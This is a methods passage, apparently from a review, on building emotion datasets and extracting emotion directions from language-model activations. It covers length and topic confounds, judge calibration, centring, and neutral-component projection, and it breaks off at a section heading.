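In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used the rewrites to look for an emotion subspace, a small set of directions that captures how a model distinguishes emotions. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each text, centred the results, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the texts vary most. They interpreted a direction by looking at the order of the emotions' average positions along it.

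In Llama 3.1 8B, the first direction looked like valence, with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. The researchers interpret the second as a sense of control and the third as a tendency to approach or avoid something. Arousal was the fourth direction, but it was the second in the story-based vectors from Claude and Gemma. The smaller set of emotions or the switch from stories to rewrites could explain this difference.

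The method assumes that emotion is the main difference among the texts, which is doubtful for Wikipedia passages. Having every topic in every emotion makes the averages for the emotions comparable. But the decomposition works on individual texts, and passages about volcanoes and tax law may differ more from each other than the angry and sad versions of the same passage do. Some of the leading directions could therefore represent topic. The emotions would still have an order along such a direction, even if the distances between them were tiny.

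Rewrites make it easy to remove what the versions of a passage share before the decomposition starts. Researchers can average the activations for all versions and subtract the result from each one, as Wang and colleagues do within each row of SEV. The subspace carries over to some extent to human-written text in English and five other languages, with average probe accuracies between 39% and 47%.

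### Natural, rewritten and synthetic text

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) combined rewrites with two other kinds of text. They had Qwen3-32B sort 300,000 Reddit comments into Ekman's six emotions and "neutral". The same model then rewrote neutral comments to express an assigned emotion while preserving the facts, and wrote about 60,000 new posts in the style of comments it had already labelled. Finally, it classified the new texts. The last column of the table combines the rewritten and synthetic texts.

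| Emotion | Natural | Rewritten | Synthetic | Rewritten or synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40,543 | 17,387 | 12,042 | 42 |
| Disgust | 11,961 | 12,537 | 7,351 | 62 |
| Fear | 6,794 | 14,791 | 8,405 | 77 |
| Joy | 45,555 | 18,895 | 9,710 | 39 |
| Sadness | 23,094 | 15,514 | 10,506 | 53 |
| Surprise | 7,773 | 14,032 | 8,763 | 75 |
| Neutral | 121,232 | 26,371 | 136 | 18 |

The mix of sources differs widely between emotions. More than three quarters of the fear texts come from Qwen, compared with less than a fifth of the neutral ones. A probe could therefore separate fear from neutral text fairly well from Qwen's style alone. Zhang and Zhong equalised the number of texts per emotion by duplicating or dropping texts at random, but this leaves the mix of sources within each emotion unchanged. Taking 6,794 texts from each source for each of the six emotions would give those emotions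 the same mix and still leave more than 122,000 texts. The neutral class has only 136 synthetic texts, so it would need more of them.

Each neutral comment received only one target emotion, so these rewrites don't form matched groups across emotions, such as an angry and a sad version of the same comment. About 22% of the rewrites still counted as neutral, perhaps because the prompt told the model to return very short or neutral comments unchanged.

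### Differences in length

Rewrites tend to be longer than their originals because models add descriptive language to convey the emotion. In *Reading with Intent*, rewrites averaged about 20 words longer, although one of the five models, Gemma, did not lengthen the passages. Zhang and Zhong's rewrites also tended to be longer than the natural comments.

Length can differ between emotions too. In Zhang and Zhong's full corpus, the median length ranged from 12 words for surprise to 27 for sadness. They suggest that people often express surprise in a brief exclamation but tell more of a story when expressing sadness. Some of this difference probably reflects how people really write, but a direction computed from the texts could still capture length instead of emotion. The usual rule of averaging from the 50th token onward wouldn't work here, since most of these texts end before that point.

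Some measures are especially sensitive to text length. *Emotions Where Art Thou* scored each neuron on each text by its highest activation on any token, then counted the neurons that could separate one emotion from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9. Across Ekman's six emotions, an average of 75% of the neurons in each layer passed, and for sadness 98% did. A longer text gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so more neurons would tend to pass for an emotion with longer texts. Repeating the count on texts of equal length would show how much length affects the results.

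In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 maths and science questions in six emotions while keeping every quantity the same. They also had a model turn each emotional version back into neutral language without seeing the original. To control for length, they had another model write non-emotional paraphrases that matched the emotional versions in length. The table shows one question, about how far a driver ends up from home, and a small Qwen model's answers.

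| Version | Words | How it describes the first leg | Answer (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | "travels west for 5 hours" | 54 |
| Neutralised | 35 | "drove west for 5 hours" | 54 |
| Paraphrase | 57 | "travels steadily west for exactly 5 hours" | 54 |
| Disgust | 56 | "drive west for a disgusting 5 hours" | 234 |

The correct answer is 54, but in the disgust version the model gave the total distance driven. Across 18 models, emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, while the paraphrases changed it by about one point, in no consistent direction.

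The activations showed a similar pattern. In the final layer of four models, the emotional versions were three to four times as far from the originals as the neutralised ones were, and the paraphrases were closer still. Length and rewording therefore account for only a small part of the shift. But the paraphrases formed their own cluster, which suggests that rewriting changes the activations regardless of emotion. To compute an emotion direction, it would be better to subtract the paraphrase from the emotional version than to subtract the original, because both texts would then share the effects of rewriting and the extra length.

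Rewrites also seem to become less accurate when they are made too emotional. When Dokme and colleagues trained their rewriting model with more weight on emotion, human ratings of intensity rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10, but the share of rewrites with all quantities intact fell from 98.7% to 0.2%. That weighting was extreme, and the training method may have made the conflict between emotion and accuracy worse than necessary. For the final dataset, they used much lower weights and replaced rewrites that had changed the problem, but some sentences still call a five-hour drive disgusting for no reason. Such sentences convey the writer's tone without describing anything that would make a person feel disgust.

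### Choosing a design

| Design | What it fixes | What it lets vary | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on shared topics | The mix of topics and the narrative form | Plot, gestures and any vocabulary outside the ban | High for many emotions, since each new one needs stories on every topic | Comparing many emotions that characters feel |
| Rewrites of one text | Topic and facts, if the rewriting is accurate | Emotion words, style and length | One rewrite per text and emotion, plus a check of the facts | Studying the emotional tone of a writer |
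| Outcome variants, as in the dataset by Wang and colleagues | The opening scenario, the people involved and most of the sentence structure | The event and the evaluative words that describe it | Low, with three short events per scenario | Comparing good, neutral and bad news, or testing an instructed emotion across all three |

Combining stories and rewrites would be more informative than enlarging either set. A "guilty" direction from stories may partly represent wrongdoing, and one from rewrites may partly represent words such as "ashamed", but the two sets are unlikely to share both problems. If a direction from the stories also picks out the guilty rewrites, where the facts are the same in every emotion, recurring plots can't fully explain that direction.

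## Checking the items before using them

Texts often break the rules set for them, such as a "happy" story that contains the word "delighted". It is worth checking the texts before recording any activations, starting with the emotion they convey, because balancing a text's length is wasted work if it conveys the wrong emotion.

### The intended emotion and no other

Sofroniew and colleagues checked their stories by reading ten random ones for each of 30 emotions, which covers 300 of the 205,200 stories and none from the other 141 emotions. If all ten stories for an emotion were good, up to 26% of its stories could still be bad, since at that rate ten random stories would all be good about 5% of the time. Such a sample can rule out widespread failure, but not a problem with one particular emotion.

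A text can also convey a second emotion besides the intended one. In one of the published "surprised" stories, Jenny finds her mother's astonishing bucket list while looking for a cookie recipe for the wake. Asking only whether the story conveys surprise would miss the grief, so readers should rate every emotion without seeing the label, as with SEV's replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, a text could pass if the intended emotion scores at least one point higher than any other.

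For the crowd-enVENT collection, Troiano and colleagues had five people read each of 1,200 event descriptions, with emotion words masked, and choose from 13 labels. The readers picked the writer's emotion about 50% of the time and agreed with each other about 52% of the time. They often mistook joy for pride, relief or surprise, and sadness for anger. The numbering of the published examples suggests that all five readers chose the writer's emotion for 210 texts and agreed on the same wrong emotion for 52. In one of these 52, the writer felt disgust at being left out of a family chat, but every reader chose sadness. In a contrastive dataset, that text belongs under sadness, since the language model gets no more information than the readers did.

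Model judges are much cheaper than people, but their accuracy varies by emotion. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four small models label 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions 40 times each, and compared how often the models and the human annotators chose each emotion. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but at most 0.13 for nervousness and 0.16 for relief. They recommend human validation for any category with a correlation below 0.3, which for GPT-5.4-mini means 16 of the 28 categories. Larger models may do better, and the sample deliberately included many comments on which people disagreed, which probably lowered the correlations.

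The judges did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as "thank" for gratitude, so they are probably least reliable on texts without emotion words. Three of the four models used the label "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and "neutral" less often, so a filter based on such a judge could wrongly reject neutral controls. Asking the same model repeatedly is also a poor way to find ambiguous texts, because the spread of its answers correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.24) with the spread of the human labels.

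### Calibrating a judge for valence and arousal

*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) contains ratings of valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) for 10,062 English sentences. Five people rated each sentence from the writer's point of view and five from the reader's. Inoshita and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 of these sentences. The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal.

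Disagreement among the human raters explains part of this gap. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using model ratings in language research, gives the limit that noisy human ratings impose:

*highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings)*

A reliability of 0.8 therefore allows a correlation of at most 0.89. In EmoBank, one reader's arousal ratings have a correlation of about 0.60 with the group average. That average includes the reader's own rating, so even if five people answered at random, each person's ratings would have a correlation of 0.45 with the average. If all five readers are equally good, the reliability of their average is roughly 0.54 for arousal and 0.79 for valence. Correlations can then be at most about 0.74 for arousal and 0.89 for valence. The models' correlation for arousal is still far below its limit.

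Models can do much better on other material. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of a standard set of images correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for arousal and 0.89 for valence. EmoBank's sentences come from sources such as newspapers, letters and travel guides, and probably differ less in arousal than those images do. GPT-4o's ratings varied less between runs than human ratings varied between people, so 20 runs of one model can't replace 20 readers.

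Researchers can test a judge on the masked crowd-enVENT texts and on EmoBank before using it on their own items. Correlations are more useful than average error for this test. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error on EmoBank because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, but it also had the lowest correlations. Both collections are public, so a judge may have seen them in training and score better on them than on new texts. For this reason, it makes sense to have people rate a sample of the new items as well.

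### Length, style and intensity

| Property | How to measure it | Simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | Predict the emotion from word count alone |
| Readability | The Dale–Chall score, based on sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words | Compare the versions of each scenario |
| Intensity | Readers' ratings of how strong the feeling is, from 1 to 5 | Check that the emotions have similar averages and ranges |
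| Arousal | Readers' ratings from calm to excited, from 1 to 5 | Check that every emotion has both calm and agitated texts |
| Narrator | First or third person | Count each type per emotion |
| Tense | Past or present | Count each type per emotion |

A classifier can also test several properties at once. Reichman and colleagues describe their text collections with features such as sentence length, variation in sentence length, word length and the share of distinct words in a text. A simple classifier given only these features, plus narrator and tense, should predict the emotion no better than chance. The share of distinct words tends to fall as a text gets longer, so it is best to calculate it on the first 50 words of each text.

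People's own writing is not balanced in these ways. In crowd-enVENT, descriptions of fear average 22.4 words and have an average intensity of 4.5 out of 5. Descriptions of events that caused no particular emotion average 17.2 words and have an average intensity of 2.1.

Generated stories can also differ in narrative person from one emotion to another. The prompt Sofroniew and colleagues used doesn't fix how many stories per emotion are in the first person. Three of the five published "angry" stories are in the first person, compared with none of the five "desperate" or five "loving" ones. This difference could easily be chance, but a script could check by counting the pronouns in all 1,200 stories per emotion. Keeman avoided the problem by writing every vignette in the third person, but the results therefore don't cover first-person text.

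Keeman set the intensity of the moderate vignettes by clinical judgement, without ratings. The emotion classifier rated them 0.287 likely to be emotional on average, between its scores for the neutral controls and the strong vignettes. This supports the overall gradient in intensity, but doesn't show that moderate rage is as intense as moderate grief.

Fear is usually more agitated than sadness, so making arousal completely equal across emotions would make some texts unnatural. A few texts about quiet dread and frantic grief would still help separate each emotion from its usual level of arousal.

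### Two models reading each other's stories

The results also depend on which model writes the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each read stories written by both models, then measured how closely the second main axis of the emotion vectors followed human arousal ratings. The correlation reached 0.45 on Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 on Apertus's.

Even a correlation of 0.21 is weak evidence of an arousal axis. It was the best result from dozens of layers, and with 171 emotions, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough for statistical significance.

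The two sets differ in length as well as dramatic intensity. Apertus's stories average about 215 words and range from 65 to 665, while Gemma's average about 144 and range from 81 to 298. With nine stories per emotion, a few very long ones could make the average length differ a good deal between emotions. One of the main axes on the Apertus stories might then partly reflect length. The stories are public, so researchers could test this by comparing each emotion's average story length with its position on the axis.

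A low correlation also doesn't mean that arousal is absent, because the measure uses only the second axis. When Apertus-8B read Gemma's stories, the correlation was 0.22 at layer 21, 0.06 at layer 22 and 0.42 at layer 23. The overall arrangement of the emotions is very similar at layers 22 and 23, so arousal had probably moved to another axis at layer 22. Predicting arousal from several axes together would be a fairer comparison.

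A sensible precaution for a new dataset is to have several models each write an equal share of the texts for every emotion, with the same length limits, and to check that each model's texts give similar emotion directions.

### Counting independent items

Six runs of one event under six instructions are not six independent samples. A standard formula estimates how many independent runs a dataset is worth:

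*effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 18 runs per scenario, SEV's 2,880 runs are equivalent to about 303 independent runs if *r* is 0.5, and only 160, the number of scenarios, if *r* is 1. Comparing runs within a scenario is still more precise than comparing unrelated texts, but the small number of scenarios limits the power of tests across topics.

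Related runs cause another problem when researchers train a probe on some of the data and test it on the rest. Suppose they randomly assign 80% of the runs to training. For any test run, the chance that none of the same event's other five runs is in the training set is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Almost every test event therefore also appears in the training set with the same outcome label, so a probe for good and bad outcomes can score well just by identifying the event.

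Splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets can also lower test accuracy. If a rage vignette is in the training set and its neutral control is in the test set, the probe may learn to associate their shared details, such as a brother and a college fund, with emotion. It will then tend to misclassify the control as emotional.

Keeping each matched group on one side of the split prevents both errors. In SEV, this means keeping all 18 runs of a scenario together. In AIPsy-Affect, each vignette includes the identifier of its control, so pairs are easy to keep together. For stories on shared topics, researchers should hold out whole topics, because all stories on a topic start from the same premise.

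### The effect of discarding failures

Researchers often discard items that didn't work, which can undo the design's balance. Wang and colleagues computed their emotion directions from successful runs only. In Qwen, out of 480 runs for each emotion, 462 succeeded when asked for anger and 405 when asked for sadness. The paper doesn't break these failures down by outcome, but asking for a sad reply to good news seems most likely to fail. If all 75 sadness failures were of this kind, only 21% of the remaining sad runs would concern good news, instead of a third. The sadness direction would then partly reflect bad news, even after subtracting an overall average.

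Subtracting the average within each event removes the event itself, but an incomplete group still causes a smaller problem. If the sad run is missing, the average covers only the other five emotions, so the result for anger is

*anger − average of five = (anger − average of six) + (sadness − average of six) / 5*

The anger direction therefore includes a fifth of the sadness direction from that event. With sadness missing from about 16% of events, the total contamination is around 3%, which is probably tolerable. It would be larger if one emotion were missing much more often.

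Keeping only complete groups avoids this, but it can discard many events. Qwen's 308 or so failures would leave 405 complete events if they overlapped as much as possible, and only 172 if each affected a different event. The remaining events would also be those the model can respond to in any emotion, which may not be typical. Rewriting or rerunning the failed items is usually better. Any study that discards items should report how many it lost for each emotion and outcome, and whether including the discarded items changes the directions.

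The same issue arises with human ratings. Buechel and Hahn removed every EmoBank rating that gave the lowest score for all three of valence, arousal and dominance, about 10% of the total, because they thought most came from careless or dishonest raters. They knew this would also remove a few honest ratings, mostly of sentences that express something like hopelessness, which is unpleasant, calm and powerless at once.

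### A worked audit

In this hypothetical example, a dataset has 40 scenarios, each written once for each of six emotions, making 240 texts. The writers aimed for 60 words per text and kept the same narrator and tense within each scenario. To test the audit, someone has added a neutral six-word phrase, such as "as the afternoon went on outside", to every sadness text.

Readers who don't know the labels recognise the intended emotion in 205 texts. If the other 35 belonged to 35 different scenarios, keeping only complete groups would leave five. The writers therefore rewrite those 35 texts and have new readers check them. The second column of the table shows the results of the first round of reading, and the remaining columns describe the dataset after the rewriting.

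| Emotion | Recognised at first (of 40) | Mean intensity | Mean length (words) | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 33 | 3.9 | 60.1 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 35 | 4.0 | 59.7 | 0.39 |
| Joy | 36 | 3.9 | 60.3 | 0.45 |
| Pride | 31 | 3.8 | 59.9 | 0.41 |
| Relief | 34 | 3.9 | 60.0 | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 36 | 3.9 | 66.0 | 0.92 |

Here an AUROC above 0.5 means texts with the given emotion tend to be longer than the others. The value of 0.92 for sadness shows the effect of the planted phrase, which lengthens those texts. The other values are slightly below 0.5 only because each of those emotions is compared with a group that includes the long sadness texts.

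Next, the researchers train a classifier on word count alone. They use 32 scenarios for training and the other eight for testing, and rotate until every scenario has been in the test set once. The classifier labels 68 of the 240 texts correctly, or 28%, where guessing would get 17%. To measure the effect of chance, they shuffle the emotion labels within each scenario 1,000 times and repeat the test. In 95% of the shuffles, accuracy is between 12% and 21%, so 28% is unlikely to be due to chance.

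The classifier's overall accuracy is 28%, but its accuracy differs greatly between emotions. It correctly labels 34 of the 40 sadness texts but only 34 of the other 200, which is no better than guessing. Researchers should therefore check the accuracy for each emotion as well as the overall accuracy.

SEV requires versions to be within 20% of each other in length, but that rule would probably have missed this problem because it doesn't limit how often the same emotion has the longer text. If lengths typically vary by about three words within each emotion, roughly nine in ten comparisons between a sadness text and another version would satisfy the rule.

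The writers delete the phrase from all 40 sadness texts, and new readers confirm that the texts still convey sadness. The AUROC for sadness falls to 0.51 and the classifier's accuracy to 17%. If the phrase had replaced six other words instead of lengthening the texts, the length check would have missed it. A classifier trained on the words themselves might still have detected it.

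## Subtracting shared content from the activations

Even carefully matched texts produce activations that mostly reflect things other than emotion, such as language, format and the situation described. Researchers remove this shared content either by subtracting an average (centring) or by deleting whole directions (neutral-component projection). Both methods are simple but can fail without any visible sign.

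### What centring removes

As a simplification, treat an activation as a sum of six parts:

*activation = general mean + scenario + outcome + emotion + interaction + noise*

The general mean is what all activations in the dataset have in common. The interaction covers anything specific to one combination of emotion and scenario, such as the way anger at a landlord differs from anger at a doctor. Noise is anything unique to a single text.

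In SEV, where every event appears under six emotion instructions, the six runs for an event have the same general mean, scenario and outcome. Subtracting their average from the angry run gives

*angry run − average of six = (anger − average emotion) + interaction + noise*

The scenario and outcome cancel exactly, so they don't need to be measured. Averaging over all 480 events then reduces the noise, and also reduces the interactions to the extent that they differ between scenarios. Any interaction that SEV's everyday scenarios have in common stays in the anger direction, which therefore represents anger about things like late reports and lost parcels rather than anger in general.

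With only one text per combination, researchers can't tell an interaction between topic and emotion from noise. The stories by Sofroniew and colleagues would let them separate the two, since there are 12 for each pairing of topic and emotion. If the angry eviction stories resemble one another more than expected from the separate effects of anger and eviction, the extra similarity is due to interaction.

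Centring also keeps every confound that changes with the emotion. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations at the last input token, which is the same in all six runs. In the first layer, the six points for each event overlap, and separate clusters for the emotions appear only from layer 9. But after centring, a probe can identify the emotion perfectly in the first layer. This is probably because the first layer's attention has copied a faint trace of the word "anger" from the instruction and centring has removed everything that hid it. The model is unlikely to have prepared an angry reply by then. The researchers also rescale each direction to length 1, which makes a faint trace look as large as a strong signal. Reporting each direction's original length as a share of the typical activation's length would show the difference.

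### Centring within groups or over the whole dataset

SEV uses within-group centring. Sofroniew and colleagues instead use grand-mean centring, which subtracts the average over all 171 emotions from the average for each emotion. The two methods give exactly the same emotion directions if every group is complete, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. For the same reason, the global mean that Wang and colleagues subtract after centring within groups is already zero unless some runs are missing.

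Khan and colleagues compare each emotion with the average of the other seven. This gives the same direction as subtracting the average of all eight, but the vector is 8/7 times as long.

Within-group centring is still better for analysing individual texts, as in the decomposition of the Wikipedia rewrites, because grand-mean centring leaves topic differences in place. The same idea works on ordinary documents. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.907 between the similarity of emotion vectors and their tendency to be active on the same tokens. Subtracting each document's own average lowered the correlation only to 0.895, so shared document topics explain little of it.

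### A worked example with two topics

A hypothetical model has activations with only two entries, one for topic and one for emotion. Texts about work lie at 4 on the topic axis and texts about home at 0. Angry texts lie at 2 on the emotion axis and sad ones at −2. A direction from sadness to anger that was unaffected by topic would point along the emotion axis.

| Anger items about work | Sadness items about work | Average for anger | Average for sadness | Difference | Cosine similarity to the emotion axis |
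|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | (4, 2) | (0, −2) | (4, 4) | 0.71 |
| 75% | 25% | (3, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, 4) | 0.89 |
| 50% | 50% | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | (0, 4) | 1.00 |

The cosine similarity in the first row is 4 / √(4² + 4²), or 0.71. This direction still doesn't separate a sad text about work from an angry text about home, because both score 1.41 on it.

Centring within topics corrects the second row. Angry work texts lie at (4, 2) and sad ones at (4, −2), so their midpoint is (4, 0). The midpoint for home is (0, 0). Subtracting each topic's midpoint leaves only the emotion, and the difference becomes (0, 4) despite the uneven split. Centring cannot correct the first row, because it has no sad work texts from which to compute a midpoint. Subtracting the average of the work texts there would remove the anger along with the topic.

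Now suppose the writer also uses short sentences in angry texts, whatever the topic. On a third axis for sentence style, angry texts lie at 3 and sad ones at 0. With perfectly balanced topics, the difference is (0, 4, 3), and its cosine similarity to the emotion axis is 0.8.

Adding more scenarios would not remove the style difference. Suppose individual texts vary at random around these positions with a standard deviation of 5 on each axis. With 50 texts per emotion, the difference between the two averages has a typical chance error of 1 on each axis. With 5,000 texts per emotion, that error falls to 0.1, but the style difference is still 3, so the estimated direction is still wrong. Comparing directions from two halves of the data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both halves have the same style difference. Writing half the angry texts in long sentences and half the sad ones in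 short sentences would fix it, because style would then be balanced in the same way as topic.

### The average emotion is not neutral

Wang and colleagues treat the average of Ekman's six emotions as "a neutral baseline", but its valence is negative because four of the six emotions are negative. On the simple scale in the table, the average is −0.5. The last three columns show what remains of each emotion's valence after subtracting different baselines. The balanced mean is the midpoint between the average positive emotion and the average negative one.

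| Emotion | Original valence | After subtracting the mean of the six | After subtracting neutral items | After subtracting a balanced mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Surprise | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger, sadness, fear or disgust | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

With the mean of the six as the baseline, surprise becomes pleasant and each negative emotion loses half its unpleasantness. The choice of baseline matters when researchers use the anger direction alone to steer a model or score a text, but not when they compare anger with sadness directly, because the difference between any two emotions is the same in every column.

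Successful steering in Llama doesn't show that the baseline is neutral, although Wang and colleagues argue that it supports this assumption. An anger direction with too little unpleasantness may still contain enough of anger's other features to change a reply's tone.

Longer lists can have the same problem. About two thirds of the 171 emotion words are negative. Scoring positive words +1, negative ones −1 and mixed ones 0 gives an average of −0.41. Subtracting that average leaves positive emotions at +1.41 and negative ones at −0.59. This could partly explain why Hollowell found longer vectors for more pleasant emotions, with a correlation of 0.41 between length and position on the valence axis. The shortest vectors belong to vaguely negative words such as "troubled", "upset" and "distressed", as expected if the subtracted average is itself vaguely negative. Hollowell doesn't suggest this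 explanation, but recomputing the lengths from a balanced mean would test it.

Subtracting the emotions' own average also forces the resulting directions to sum to zero. With two emotions, the directions must be exact opposites. With six directions of equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs must be −0.2, so some of the opposition between emotions comes from the subtraction itself. With 171 emotions, the effect is negligible.

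Balancing the emotions that go into the mean is often the easiest improvement. Khan and colleagues already balance theirs for valence, with four positive emotions (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four negative ones (sadness, anger, fear and disgust). But a mean balanced for valence may still be high or low in arousal.

Neutral items avoid this dependence on the list of emotions, as long as they match the emotional items in every other way. For SEV, researchers could add a seventh instruction, "Always reply in a neutral tone", which would take 480 more runs. Xing and colleagues wouldn't need new text because all seven of their sources already have a neutral class. They currently use it only to find directions to remove, and centre the activations on the mean of Ekman's six emotions.

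The drawback of a neutral baseline is that every emotion direction includes whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text in general. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) calls this "generic emotionality". It computes directions for the 27 GoEmotions categories from word embeddings and removes the part of each direction that lies along their average.

Removing such a shared direction can also remove the emotion. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, three of four emotion directions had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.94 with one shared direction. Steering towards anger mostly produced happy-sounding speech, with scores of 0.334 for happiness and 0.184 for anger. Removing half of the shared direction raised the anger score to 0.288 and lowered the happiness score to 0.162. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to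 0.016, lower than without any steering. Steering towards surprise got worse as more of the shared direction was removed. The shared direction apparently contained part of what made the speech sound angry, so trying several amounts is safer than removing all of it by default.

### Neutral-component projection

Neutral-component projection removes directions along which neutral texts differ greatly from one another, because those directions probably represent something other than emotion. Researchers estimate the directions from neutral text alone. The usual procedure has four steps.

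1. Run a set of neutral texts through the model and compute one activation for each.
2. Subtract their average and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the neutral activations vary most.
3. Keep the leading components until they account for at least 50% of the variance.
4. Remove from each emotion direction the part that lies along these components.

The last step uses the formula

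*cleaned direction = direction − Σ (direction · component) × component*

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, each component has length 1, and the sum runs over the components kept in step 3. Researchers usually rescale the result to length 1.

In the two-topic example, the table shows how projection changes the badly confounded direction (4, 4) for three kinds of neutral text.

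| How the neutral texts vary | Component removed | What remains of (4, 4) | Cosine similarity to the emotion axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By topic only | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | 1.00 |
| By topic, but the work texts are slightly angry | (0.97, 0.24) | (−0.7, 2.8) | 0.97 |
| By emotion only, from slightly angry to slightly sad | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 0.00 |

In the first row, projection succeeds where centring could not, because the neutral texts supply the missing information about how work differs from home. In the last row, projection removes the emotion and keeps the topic. Real neutral texts are probably most like the second row, but it's hard to be sure without having people rate them for mood.

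Projection can remove topic only if the neutral texts vary across the same topics as the emotional ones. Sofroniew and colleagues use neutral dialogues on the same topics as their stories, but some of the dialogues are about programming. The largest differences among the dialogues may therefore be between code and prose, and removing those would do little for stories that contain no code. Neutral stories are a closer match to emotional stories than dialogues are. *Reading Between The Lines* uses 250 neutral stories, and van der Ben and colleagues use 40.

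The method also can't remove a feature that all the neutral texts share, because step 2 subtracts their average. If every neutral text has long sentences, sentence length won't appear among the components, and the anger direction will still reflect the short sentences in the angry texts.

Centring is still necessary when using projection. Van der Ben and colleagues describe projecting the average activation for each emotion without first subtracting a mean. This doesn't affect their main analyses, because principal component analysis centres the data. But the vectors may still contain much of the general mean, so anyone steering with them should centre them first.

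Yong and colleagues take their components from the emotional data instead. They compute the shift from each neutral reply to its emotional partner, centre the shifts, and remove the directions along which they vary most, assuming these represent the task. But the shifts could also vary greatly in how strongly each reply expresses its emotion, in which case the method would remove intensity. Components from neutral text are less likely to cause this problem, though that text has to be collected separately.

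### One component with almost all the variance

The 50% threshold is a convention, and its effect depends on the model and the texts. In the two Qwen models that Khan and colleagues studied, one component accounts for 99.74% and 99.12% of the variance among neutral comments at the chosen layers, so any threshold between 30% and 70% would remove only that component.

The component may reflect text length rather than topic, since a single topic difference seems unlikely to be this dominant. Many language models produce extremely large values at the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Khan and colleagues average over all the tokens in a comment, so the first token counts for a tenth of the average in a ten-token comment but only a fiftieth in a 50-token one. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show whether this is the cause. If it is, projection mainly corrected a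 problem with the averaging.

### Raw and projected directions compared

Khan et al. and Hollowell both publish results with and without projection. In the table, AUROC measures how well each direction picks out comments with its own emotion label, averaged over all layers and eight emotions. The cosine similarity compares a valence direction built from the emotion vectors with one built from positive and negative tweets. The Gemma rows give correlations with human ratings.

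| Model | Measure | Raw | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AUROC for emotion | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AUROC for emotion | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine similarity to the tweet direction | 0.076 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Cosine similarity to the tweet direction | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Accuracy of a sentiment probe on tweets | 88.66% | 87.99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy of a sentiment probe on tweets | 90.70% | 90.09% |
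| Gemma 2 27B | Valence | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Arousal | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Gemma 2 27B, static embeddings | Valence | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 2 27B, static embeddings | Arousal | 0.282 | 0.179 |

In the Qwen models, projection turns nearly useless directions into good ones but makes the sentiment probe slightly worse. Both can happen because the probe receives scores on all eight emotion directions and can learn to weight them so that an irrelevant component cancels out. A single direction can't cancel that component on its own, so it benefits much more from projection.

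Projection also improved steering, which likewise uses a single direction. Khan and colleagues added the valence direction at 5% of the activation's size and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the labels "positive" and "negative" for tweets. In the 3B model, the raw direction shifted the preference by 0.276, the projected direction by 1.214, and the most effective of 50 random directions by 0.590. If most of the raw direction's length lies along the one dominant component, most of the added vector does little to shift the preference. By contrast, removing the emotion directions from the activations reduced accuracy about as much with the raw directions as with the projected ones.

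The gains in Gemma are much smaller. Hollowell's projected valence correlation comes from 45 emotions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.85, so a rise of 0.04 means little. Sofroniew and colleagues also report only a modest benefit in Claude. Projection reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in scores, but their qualitative findings were the same with raw vectors. Both studies average from the 50th token onward, which leaves out the first token and may be why there was less to correct.

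Projection can still change the vectors substantially. In Gemma, it removed 18% of their variance, while removing 100 random directions from a space with 4,608 dimensions would remove only about 2%. The emotion vectors therefore overlap substantially with the directions along which neutral text varies. This overlap could reflect topic, emotion or both. In the static embeddings, the correlation with arousal fell by 0.10 after projection, which might mean that projection removed some emotional information, though with 45 emotions a change of that size could be due to chance.

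*Reading Between The Lines* tested its projected directions on 40 new stories for each of 23 emotions. The correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 for guessing. The directions therefore distinguish the emotions in such stories, but this comparison can't show whether projection helped.

Researchers can directly test what projection removes by training a probe on the deleted part of each activation. The test needs a dataset with balanced topics and should hold out whole topics for testing. If the probe can identify emotions from the deleted part alone, projection is discarding emotion, or something closely tied to it, and a lower threshold or a more neutral set of texts would be better. Researchers should also publish every direction both with and without projection, since both versions take little compute and can behave very differently.

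### Which tokens to use

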